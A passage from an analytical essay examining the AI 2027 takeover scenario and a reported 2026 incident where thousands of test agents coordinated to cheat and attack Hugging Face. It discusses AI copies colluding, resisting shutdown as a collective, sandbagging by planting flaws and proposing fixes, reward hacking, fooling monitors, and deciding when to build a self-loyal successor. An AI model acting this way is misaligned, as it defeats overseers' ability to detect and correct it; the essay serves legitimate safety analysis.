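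The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. The paper has almost no direct evidence of that quantity's value, so it makes a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefits of AI coding help were still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

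On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the paper finds signs that each point is becoming more valuable. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

AI 2027 needs only a very large speed-up that lasts until Agent-5 is finished, not a self-sustaining loop. If Anthropic's fourfold gain were real and carried over fully into research speed, going from a fourfold to a fiftyfold speed-up would take about 29 more index points if each point added 9%, or 18 if each added 15%. Either increase is larger than the total increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8.

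A temporary spurt of progress could cover part of that distance. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed then falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. AI might also become excellent at tasks that software can check, such as making code run faster, while remaining mediocre at others. Such an Agent-4 could speed up much of OpenBrain's research but might be poor at winning officials' trust.

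Forecasters have disagreed widely. In an August 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 8%. That tripling corresponds to a multiplier of only 5 in AI 2027. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help.

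### The capture at a slower pace

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, step 1 never happens in the way AI 2027 requires. Companies would still give a lot of research to copies of one model, but people would continue to direct that research and could mostly follow it. Step 7 probably wouldn't happen either, because Agent-4 learns how to shape Agent-5 by doing years of work in a month. Without a sudden jump in ability, the older models that monitor the new one in step 8 would be much more likely to succeed, and there would be no superhuman AIs to make the bargain in step 9.

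Step 2 would still hold on this view. The joint statement predicts that AIs will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. It warns against relying on alignment as the only defence and against letting AIs control datacentres or technology companies. It also says that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. A misaligned model could still hold back on research that threatened it, as in step 4, though people would have longer to notice.

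In AI 2027, about 51 months of ordinary AI progress happens in the two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5, if the multiplier stays at 50 and computing power grows as usual. The same progress would take much longer at lower multipliers.

| Progress multiplier | Time from Agent-4 to Agent-5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 months |
| 25 | 4 months |
| 10 | 9 months |
| 4 | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 3 years and 5 months |

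With 20 months, the committee in step 6 could order a proper investigation instead of having to either act on inconclusive evidence or ignore it. A rival would also have time to build a comparable model, and DeepCent being only two months behind would be much less frightening.

But slower progress would probably mean more models between Agent-4 and Agent-5, and each would give an older model a chance to influence a newer one. Suppose there were four such handovers, with a 30% chance each time that staff would notice something wrong. The chance that they would notice at least once would be 76% if the handovers were independent, but still only 30% if a blind spot that hid the problem at one handover would hide it at all four.

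The capture can also happen under human supervision. OpenBrain's staff tell Agent-4 to design Agent-5 and then supervise the work, an arrangement close to level 4 on the scale Anthropic uses, but they fail because they don't understand the work. Slower progress makes this less likely, but a hurried company could still fail to understand what its models were doing at a multiplier of 4, especially if it had stopped reviewing most of their code.

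### Buterin's case for better defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He objects that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost unlimited destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

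He starts with the biological weapons that kill almost everyone in the race ending. In his rough estimate, cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A disease that each person would otherwise pass to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one and die out. Constant genetic monitoring would also make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed.

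Buterin makes a similar case about hacking and persuasion. Attackers may find more bugs at first, but once developers have equally good tools, they can remove the bugs before releasing their software. People could also have their own AI to warn them about manipulation. He thinks it might be enough to give these AIs to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

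These defences could deter an attack without guaranteeing a human victory, because an AI that already has a comfortable position may not risk an attack that could partly fail. Buterin concedes that the biological defences he proposes wouldn't stop insect-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either could give an AI such a sudden and complete win.

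His defences depend on three conditions: local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't disable their systems all at once, and it doesn't control what everyone reads and hears. By 2030 in AI 2027, at least the first condition no longer holds. The two strongest AIs have merged their interests in Consensus-1, which both governments trust, so the second-strongest AI isn't available to install the filters. Lifland's view that human extinction is overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything is a reasonable answer for that point in the story, but a weaker one for 2027 and 2028, when people could still decide not to depend on so few AIs.

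If Buterin is right, the deadly ending of step 9 becomes much less likely, and independent advisers might stop officials from trusting Agent-5 in step 8. Steps 1 to 7 would be largely unaffected, because they happen inside OpenBrain and defenses such as air filters wouldn't prevent them. Agent-4 could still take control of its successor's training, but if it then found that the successor couldn't safely take over, it might bargain instead, as it does in the 2026 rewrite.

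Buterin concludes that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned could make people less safe, since nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He would rather slow the most advanced systems and spread AI capabilities widely enough to keep a balance of power. Slower progress would help his plan, because filters, sensors and secure hardware take time to install. The plan also requires defenders to have AIs that are loyal to them. Distributing AIs widely would spread a hidden flaw if most of them were copies of a few models that shared it.

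## Whether copies of one model share goals and act together

In AI 2027, any one of Agent-4's 300,000 copies could reveal the plot to OpenBrain's staff. A human conspiracy of that size would leak almost at once. Whether this one leaks depends on how independently the copies behave.

Suppose each of the 300,000 copies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting the plot. If the copies decide independently, the chance that none reports it is (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 5%. If they share one disposition, so that either all of them report it or none do, the chance that none reports it is 99.999%. The expected number of reports is three in both cases, because the shared disposition leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance that all 300,000 copies report the plot.

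Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. If they formed 1,000 independent teams whose members always acted alike, and each team had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting the plot, there would still be a 99% chance that no team reported it. Each team would need a 0.3% chance of reporting to make a leak as likely as it is with 300,000 independent copies. OpenBrain's protection comes from the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of copies.

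### What the copies have in common

Shared weights give every copy the same starting dispositions, and AI 2027 also describes training that rewards teamwork. In one of Agent-3's exercises, a copy and a thousand others get a few hundred chips and some research problems to work on together. They score higher for more impressive progress. A copy that hoarded chips or misled the others would lower its own score, so this training should favour copies that trust and help one another.

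Other kinds of training could have the opposite effect. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that if a company rewards each agent for its own contribution, agents may claim credit they don't deserve or hide their work to stop others taking it. Agents that learn by competing may come to exploit and threaten one another. AI 2027 assumes the scoring method most favourable to unity, though a company that wanted a productive workforce might well choose the same method.

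Shared memory should help the copies coordinate even more closely. In AI 2027, Agent-5's 400,000 copies use a global memory bank and work together as a "near-perfect hive mind". The memory bank would also be a good place for OpenBrain to look for evidence of a plot, but only if the company could reliably read neuralese.

Identical copies also give OpenBrain a way to catch lies. Its safety team can give Agent-3 an experiment, wipe its memory, and then present the experiment again as an abstract puzzle. Or it can ask for an opinion of the same plan twice, attributing the plan first to OpenBrain and then to a competitor. If the answers differ, something is wrong. This works against a model that lies carelessly or adjusts its answers to please people, but much less well if training has left all the copies with the same reasons to lie, because they may settle on the same false answer without agreeing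 on it beforehand.

### What could divide them

Copies with the same weights can want incompatible things. If training makes every copy want to finish its own task, that shared trait may lead two copies to fight over the same chips. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents into a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

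Anthropic chose the conflicting goals, so this experiment doesn't show how often copies would clash in a company that gave them compatible tasks. It is still a good reason to doubt that agents will be allies just because they come from the same model.

The copies in AI 2027 aren't always identical. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so today's copies differ slightly from yesterday's. Later, groups of Agent-5 copies work with government secrets on separate, extra-secure computers, after special training in keeping those secrets. AI 2027 treats these groups as loyal members of the collective, but a split seems most likely to begin in a group like this, which has its own training and information and a duty to withhold that information from others.

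It is also unclear what a copy would be loyal to, because sharing weights does not determine what it identifies with. A copy of Agent-4 could identify with its current task, with every copy on the same weights, with the whole line of Agents, or with the honest assistant that OpenBrain tells it to be. OpenBrain's researchers suspect that a model's "true goals" is a massive oversimplification. If a copy saw itself as the honest assistant, it might regard a plotting copy as a malfunction and report it.

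### From copies that accept shutdown to a collective that resists it

AI 2027 describes the Agent-4 collective as having a drive to survive that none of its individual copies has. There are two ways to make sense of this.

One possibility is that the drive comes from how the copies organise their work. If every copy stops when staff tell it to, but first passes its unfinished work to another copy, the work goes on until someone stops all of them at once, even though no copy ever resists. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each accept correction and still form a group that doesn't.

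The other possibility is that every copy has a drive to preserve the group rather than itself, like a worker bee that dies defending its hive. Training that scores whole teams could plausibly produce such a drive. It would then be in the weights, but a test that threatened a single copy with shutdown would not detect it.

Either explanation could account for a collective that is hard to stop, but neither is enough to explain one that decides to deceive its developer and carries out a plan over two months. To do that, copies would have to discuss their situation, agree on what to do and keep to it as individual copies were started and stopped. The comparison with companies doesn't explain how they would do this, because companies have owners and managers who want them to survive. AI 2027 gives decent reasons to expect a collective that persists, but it mostly assumes that the collective will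 plot.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, copies of a real model cooperated on a large scale without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could hack, and each was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in shared software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex,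 was one of the three investigators. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Using the same model seems to have helped the agents work together. They often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Two agents apparently thought of personal mailboxes independently. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, which Anderson says the company had not detected. Two days later, agents in the new tests were exchanging messages again.

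The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring software would check how they had found their answers and reject any they had got by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but hundreds of them then spent days trying to get around the check they expected. The belief came from a research paper about the test, so their shared reading partly explains the mistake. But it apparently went uncorrected even though so many agents were exchanging ideas.

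The agents organised themselves much like a company. One agent coordinated several large projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. But their coordination fell far short of a near-perfect hive mind. The agents developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan, but they didn't always follow them. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead. Some overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

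Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might teach the others something. One reasoned, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay for two hours, and seems to have agreed only after another agent pressured it. Many of these volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. An agent that still expected to pass dropped its risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the danger to its task seemed too great.

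METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring software or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
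| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

These classifications, which METR didn't have time to check closely, suggest that most agents had reasons of their own to join. OpenAI had given them the same kind of task, many faced the same obstacle, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. People with little else in common also cooperate in such circumstances. The agents were also willing to help their peers, but this seems to explain less of their cooperation.

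The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which group one counts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. But the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of all the agents OpenAI launched, assuming there were at least 20,000. Most of the 1,200 had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, and nobody knows how many of the other agents would have taken part if they had found it.

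Agents usually recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had gained. Anderson, writing on the day METR published its findings, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

That silence is worrying, but it is weak evidence about how a workforce as large as Agent-4's would behave. If 1,200 agents decided independently and none reported the group, the chance of any one agent reporting it could still be as high as about 0.25%. At that rate, 300,000 independent copies would produce about 750 reports. The agents may also have had nobody obvious to tell. If their decisions were closely correlated, the 1,200 silences would amount to only a few separate observations.

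The incident is strong evidence that copies of a current model can find one another, divide up work and take risks for the group, but much weaker evidence that they share a lasting goal. Their aim throughout was to pass a test. Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, after a large batch of agents, including the attack's eleven main coordinators, stopped running at once. The lack of useful results probably contributed too. This group depended more on a few of its members than the Agent-4 collective does.

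Training may also explain much of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of their deference to training in which agents take orders from a coordinating agent. An agent that habitually does what other agents ask could join an attack without caring much about the result. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would do something more harmful in other settings.

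Another reason for caution is that METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because there were about 1,300 very long records to review. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

### Misalignment without a lasting goal

Anderson argues that this kind of behaviour is dangerous even if the agents have no lasting goal. Many copies could become misaligned together because they are in the same situation, then return to normal when it changes. The trigger might be an idea that one agent passes to others, or something in a shared environment, such as an AI company's codebase, which much of its internal workforce reads.

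If Anderson is right, a company can't prove its workforce safe just by showing that its model doesn't pursue the same wrong goal everywhere. He recommends that monitors always be different models from the one they supervise, ideally from different families, because copies of the same model could fail at the same time. A study he cites found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. He also points to copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs, so unsanctioned cooperation isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

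Temporary misalignment could be enough for steps 3 and 4 of AI 2027, in which copies protect their group and hold back on research. It fits step 7 less well, because designing Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 takes weeks and involves many copies, which must keep the same aim as their tasks and contexts change. Written records could help with this. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent near the end of its budget passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. A purpose can therefore outlast the copy that first had it, although this one lasted only days and stayed within the test.

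### The same mistakes in different companies' models

A company that doesn't trust copies of its own model might use another developer's model, but this is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasts on 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left 414 questions and hardly changed the average correlation. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

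Such correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a second or third opinion. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging 3 ÷ (1 + 2r) independent ones. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

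Any sensible forecasters would show some of the correlation seen in the models, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors correlate, especially if the models come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models. A company would want an accurate auditor, but accurate models may be the most likely to make the same mistakes as the model being audited.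 Some of this correlation could have an innocent explanation, since accurate models may be especially likely to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

Models can share mistakes without sharing goals, just as two lawyers can misread a contract in the same way and still want opposite outcomes. If Elara-3 in the 2026 rewrite had the same blind spots as Agent-4, it might fail to notice that Agent-4 was misaligned, but it wouldn't therefore have a reason to help Agent-4. These studies weaken the case for using a rival's model as an auditor, but they don't support the idea that separate companies' models will take the same side.

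### Bargains between AIs that want different things

AIs with different goals may still cooperate if fighting would do them both too much harm. Gatlen illustrates this with a conflict between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they destroy each other, a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10% chance that DeepCent's AI wins. They could instead hold a lottery that doubles each AI's chance of gaining control, to 80% for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent's AI.

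They could also divide the world's resources. If each AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, both would gain from any split that gave Agent-5 more than 40% and DeepCent's AI more than 10%. Many deals would meet those conditions without the two AIs sharing any goal. The same logic applies to the division of space in AI Futures Project's 2026 rewrite, where one of the three AIs bargains on behalf of people.

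Gatlen nevertheless doubts that such a deal would work, mainly because of four practical problems.

- **Checking.** A weaker AI may not be able to tell whether a stronger one is cheating. It is like someone buying a used car who knows that the seller knows more about it, and it may demand more than the stronger AI will give.
- **Combining values.** An AI's values may be so tangled up with the rest of its network that nobody can extract them and build them into a joint successor.
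- **Time.** A long negotiation gives people longer to become suspicious, and gives other developers time to build something stronger.
- **Enforcement.** No more powerful third party exists to make either AI keep its promise. Even the lottery fails if the loser refuses to be deleted.

The most serious problem in AI 2027's version is probably whether DeepCent-2 could check Agent-5's work. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best people in every field by the middle of the year. Even with a gradual replacement, DeepCent-2 would have to understand what Agent-5 had put into Consensus-1. DeepCent-2 could still have something to bargain with without being Agent-5's equal, since it might, for instance, persuade China to threaten American datacentres. Gatlen thinks there is about a 70% chance that DeepCent's AI would have enough influence to make a deal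 worthwhile if negotiating had no downsides.

All of this would be easier for copies of one model. They are about equally capable, they can use the same memory, and they have little need to combine their values if those already match. But if training or experience gave groups of copies different goals, those groups would face weaker versions of the same problems.

### Which of the nine steps need shared goals

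Most of AI 2027 depends on copies of the same model sharing goals and acting together. Much less of it depends on agreement between model generations, and only the last step requires AIs from different developers to cooperate.

| Step in AI 2027 | Across copies | Across generations | Across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenBrain hands its research to copies of one model | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
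| 2. Training rewards success more than honesty | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 3. The collective protects itself | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 4. Agent-4 holds back on research that threatens it | Needed among the copies doing that research | Not needed | Not needed |
| 5. The evidence remains circumstantial | Needed, or a copy might confess | Agent-3 must not take Agent-4's side | Not needed |
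| 6. The committee votes to continue | Needed, because a confession could change the vote | Not needed | Not needed |
| 7. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 | Copies must accept one goal for Agent-5 | Agent-5 must serve Agent-4 | Not needed |
| 8. Agent-5's monitors fail | Needed among Agent-5's copies | Agent-4 must take Agent-5's side | Not needed |
| 9. Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's AI | Needed on each side | Consensus-1 must serve both AIs | Compatible interests are enough |

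Models that are misaligned in similar ways aren't necessarily allies, and the plot of AI 2027 depends on some generations cooperating and others not. Agent-3 exposes Agent-4 because it has no loyalty to it, but Agent-4 helps Agent-5 deceive OpenBrain's staff because it designed Agent-5 to be loyal.

People get a chance to intervene because Agent-3 acts independently of Agent-4. If it had sided with Agent-4, there would have been no memo and no vote. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to rely less on that independence, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack carried out mostly by copies of another OpenAI model. However, the Sol copies had the same kind of task as the other attackers, while OpenBrain assigns Agent-3 to test Agent-4.

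Whatever traits models pass on to one another in training, Agent-4 has to deliberately make Agent-5's goal match its own, and its copies must first accept that goal. This may require less unity than it seems, because the goal leaves the details for later, so copies that disagree about them could all support it.

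## Whether a misaligned workforce could and would align its successor to itself

Even if all 300,000 copies of Agent-4 agree on a plan, they still have to build a smarter system that serves them. OpenBrain tried much the same thing with Agent-4 and failed. If Agent-4 fails too, Agent-5 could turn on Agent-4 as Agent-4 turned on OpenBrain. An Agent-4 that foresaw this might refuse to build Agent-5, or hold back while appearing to work on it.

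### Why an AI might not want a smarter successor

The general argument predates AI 2027. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applied the usual case for fearing AI to the AIs themselves. That case is that a very capable AI need not have good goals, that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and that nobody knows how to instil a chosen goal reliably. These points apply equally when the creator is another AI.

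Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that gets reward for making paper clips. It has always made them by bending metal, so it comes to care about bending. It then trains a more capable AI on the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting instead, so the old AI has created a rival for the world's metal. The old AI could easily copy the reward, but to copy its goal it would have had to find that goal among billions of parameters, which people can't do with AIs either.

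Something similar happened in an experiment that Salib cites. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they put it in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on which abilities it gains first. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger would go ahead, and one that had already solved alignment could do so safely. He expects AIs to recognise the danger before they gain the other two abilities, because most people can understand it, while few can improve the best AI and nobody can yet align a smarter one. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau when AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs can influence it.

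AI 2027 has no such plateau. Agent-3 helps build Agent-4 without worrying about it, because it has hardly thought about its own long-term goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also disagrees with Salib. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. But that is a reason for an AI to build a smarter system only if the new system has the same goals.

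Gatlen makes the same objection about Agent-4 in particular. He puts the chance that it could align Agent-5 well enough within a month at 7.4%, and the chance that it would believe it had done so at 21.3%. If it didn't believe so, he gives a 58.2% chance that its stalling would delay Agent-5 by at least three months. These figures imply about a 46% chance of such a delay (0.787 × 0.582).

He calls these numbers intuitions, so the decimals mean little. But given the gap between the 7.4% and the 21.3%, Agent-4 would be right only about a third of the times it felt confident, even if it always recognised success. In the other cases it would build an Agent-5 that didn't serve it.

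Gatlen also suggests that Agent-4 might stall by writing code not much better than Agent-3's, or by letting a predictable flaw into Agent-5, reporting it, and proposing a promising line of research to fix it. The second tactic would look like conscientious safety work to OpenBrain.

AI 2027 accepts part of this, since its Agent-4 holds back on capabilities research that would get it replaced. The disagreement is mostly about how long Agent-4 would need to hold back.

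### When building is better than waiting

Waiting is also risky for Agent-4. Salib acknowledges that people may keep building better models and stop running the old ones. He thinks AIs might prevent this by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. Agent-4 could do that inside OpenBrain, but it would have much less influence over DeepCent's research.

Let p be the chance that a model with other goals replaces Agent-4 if it waits, and let q be the chance that an Agent-5 it built now would keep its goals. Agent-4 also has to value four outcomes:

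- S: Agent-5 is loyal.
- F: Agent-5 is disloyal.
- W: Agent-4 waits and keeps its position.
- R: Agent-4 waits and loses its position to another model.

Building is worth qS + (1 − q)F on average, and waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pR. If Agent-4 prefers a loyal Agent-5 to a disloyal one, building is better when

q > [(1 − p)W + pR − F] ÷ (S − F).

Suppose Agent-4 values a loyal Agent-5 at 100, keeping its position at 60, and either being replaced or building a disloyal Agent-5 at 0. If it has a 30% chance of being replaced if it waits, waiting is worth 0.7 × 60, or 42, so it should build only if it is more than 42% sure that Agent-5 would be loyal. If the chance of loyalty is 7.4%, Gatlen's figure, it should build only if its chance of being replaced is above about 88%.

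The answer also depends heavily on what a disloyal Agent-5 would do. It might still share some of Agent-4's drives, such as the drive to do AI research, which would make it better for Agent-4 than a model that followed the Spec. Or it might hunt down every copy of Agent-4, whereas OpenBrain might only put the weights in storage. The table shows how confident Agent-4 would need to be in Agent-5's loyalty in each case, using the same invented values for the other outcomes.

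| Chance of replacement if Agent-4 waits | Disloyal Agent-5 worth 20 | Worth 0 | Worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 54% | 69% |
| 30% | 28% | 42% | 61% |
| 60% | 5% | 24% | 49% |
| 90% | Any chance is enough | 6% | 37% |

Agent-4 could also use the extra time to study alignment, as Gatlen expects it to. Suppose it is 50% sure now that it could align Agent-5 to itself, and would be 80% sure in three months. If success is worth 100, and being replaced or building an Agent-5 that isn't aligned to it is worth 0, then building now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 80 multiplied by the chance that Agent-4 hasn't been replaced by then. It should wait if its chance of being replaced in those three months is below 37.5%. Close rivals would raise that chance, so they might push Agent-4 into building a successor it didn't trust, much as fear of DeepCent pushes OpenBrain into relying on Agent-4.

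All this assumes that Agent-4 chooses actions by comparing their long-term outcomes. A model with a strong urge to finish its tasks might build Agent-5 because OpenBrain asked it to. OpenBrain's training would probably favour such models, because staff would retrain one that visibly stalled. A model that doesn't care what its successor wants has no reason to refuse to build it, but it also has no reason to secretly make it loyal to itself.

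### How far more labour would help

The main reason AI 2027 gives for expecting Agent-4 to succeed is the size of its workforce, whose copies together do about 1.5 million years of research in a month. That figure exaggerates the advantage, because waiting for experiments limits the speedup in algorithmic research to about 50 times. If alignment research sped up by the same factor, Agent-4 would make about four years of ordinary progress in a month. Interpretability research needs fewer chips and might go faster. But Agent-4 may lack a clear idea of what it would mean for a much smarter system to share its goals, and extra researchers don't help much if they all make the same conceptual mistake.

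Kokotajlo and Lifland describe another weakness, though only in Agent-3, which is worse at alignment research than at making models more capable. This is partly because OpenBrain hardly trained it on alignment and partly because alignment research is a harder skill to train. Agent-4 comes from the same company with the same priorities, so it may well have the same weakness.

Real AIs can already do some alignment research when they have a way to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared results. They were not allowed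 to copy a stronger model's behaviour. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the people couldn't revise their ideas.

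In the trial most like Agent-4's task, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best set, of only about 2,400 examples, brought that version to an alignment score of 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a much smaller gap than the one between Agent-4 and Agent-5.

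These methods don't depend on the goal being a good one. A workforce that can make a model less sycophantic could probably use similar training to make it more deferential to the workforce. But Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score for each problem, and caution that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Agent-4 needs to know whether Agent-5 will still protect it after becoming far more powerful, and it can't measure that in advance. Agent-4 behaved well in OpenBrain's tests because it recognised them, and Agent-5 could do the same in Agent-4's tests.

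Adding more agents didn't produce a wide range of ideas either. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Scores still kept rising, so this narrowness did little harm on problems with a clear measure. It could do more harm where the usual approach is wrong and no test reveals it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of this kind of failure even when the AI doing the research is honest. The research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor AIs notice, leading everyone to wrongly believe that the next model is aligned. Agent-4 doesn't want to fool itself, but OpenBrain trained it to impress automated graders, and it may keep that habit when it works for itself.

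Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. If Agent-4 tested 20 disloyal designs for Agent-5, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

### Whether one simple goal would keep Agent-4 safe

Agent-4 learns how its own network operates, so it doesn't rely on training alone. This partly answers Salib's objection, because an AI that could find its own goals could in principle write them into another system. Salib concedes that an AI might stop improving itself just before its values drifted, but doubts it could do so without first solving interpretability.

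AI 2027 therefore answers Salib only by assuming that Agent-4 makes the breakthrough in about a month. The same breakthrough makes Agent-5 much more capable, so Agent-4 has little time to check its understanding before it has to rely on that understanding.

Giving Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, should make that checking easier. A single goal is easier to write down than a jumble of drives, and easier for Agent-5 to pass on. By the time OpenBrain is using Agent-5, Agent-5 has already worked out how to align the next system to itself. Even so, the risk of losing the goal adds up over a long series of successors. If each handover had a 90% chance of preserving the goal, it would survive five handovers only 59% of the time.

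Keeping Agent-4 safe is also not a simple goal, because Agent-4 might be safest as a stored file that nobody ever runs. To rule that out, AI 2027 has Agent-5 protect Agent-4's ability to grow and flourish in the ways Agent-4 wants. But Agent-5 then has to judge what Agent-4 wants, a question Agent-4 had put off.

If Agent-4 built a copy of itself into Agent-5, the copy might be able to veto plans that Agent-4 would dislike. But the copy would help only if the rest of Agent-5 described those plans to it honestly, and Agent-4's history with Agent-3 suggests that a smarter system can learn to look good to a less capable judge.

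### What a jumble of drives would want to keep

Agent-4 hasn't yet decided which of its drives it endorses. Postponing that decision is sensible if Agent-5 keeps Agent-4's options open in the meantime.

One reader thought this fitted badly with the race ending, in which the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. If Agent-4 still has much to work out about its own values, killing people looks like a mistake that a loyal Agent-5 would avoid. Agent-4 also learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about why killing is wrong, and the reader couldn't see when this stopped influencing it. The reader also asked why the AIs wouldn't keep some existing people, since the ending includes engineered, human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of what the AIs do.

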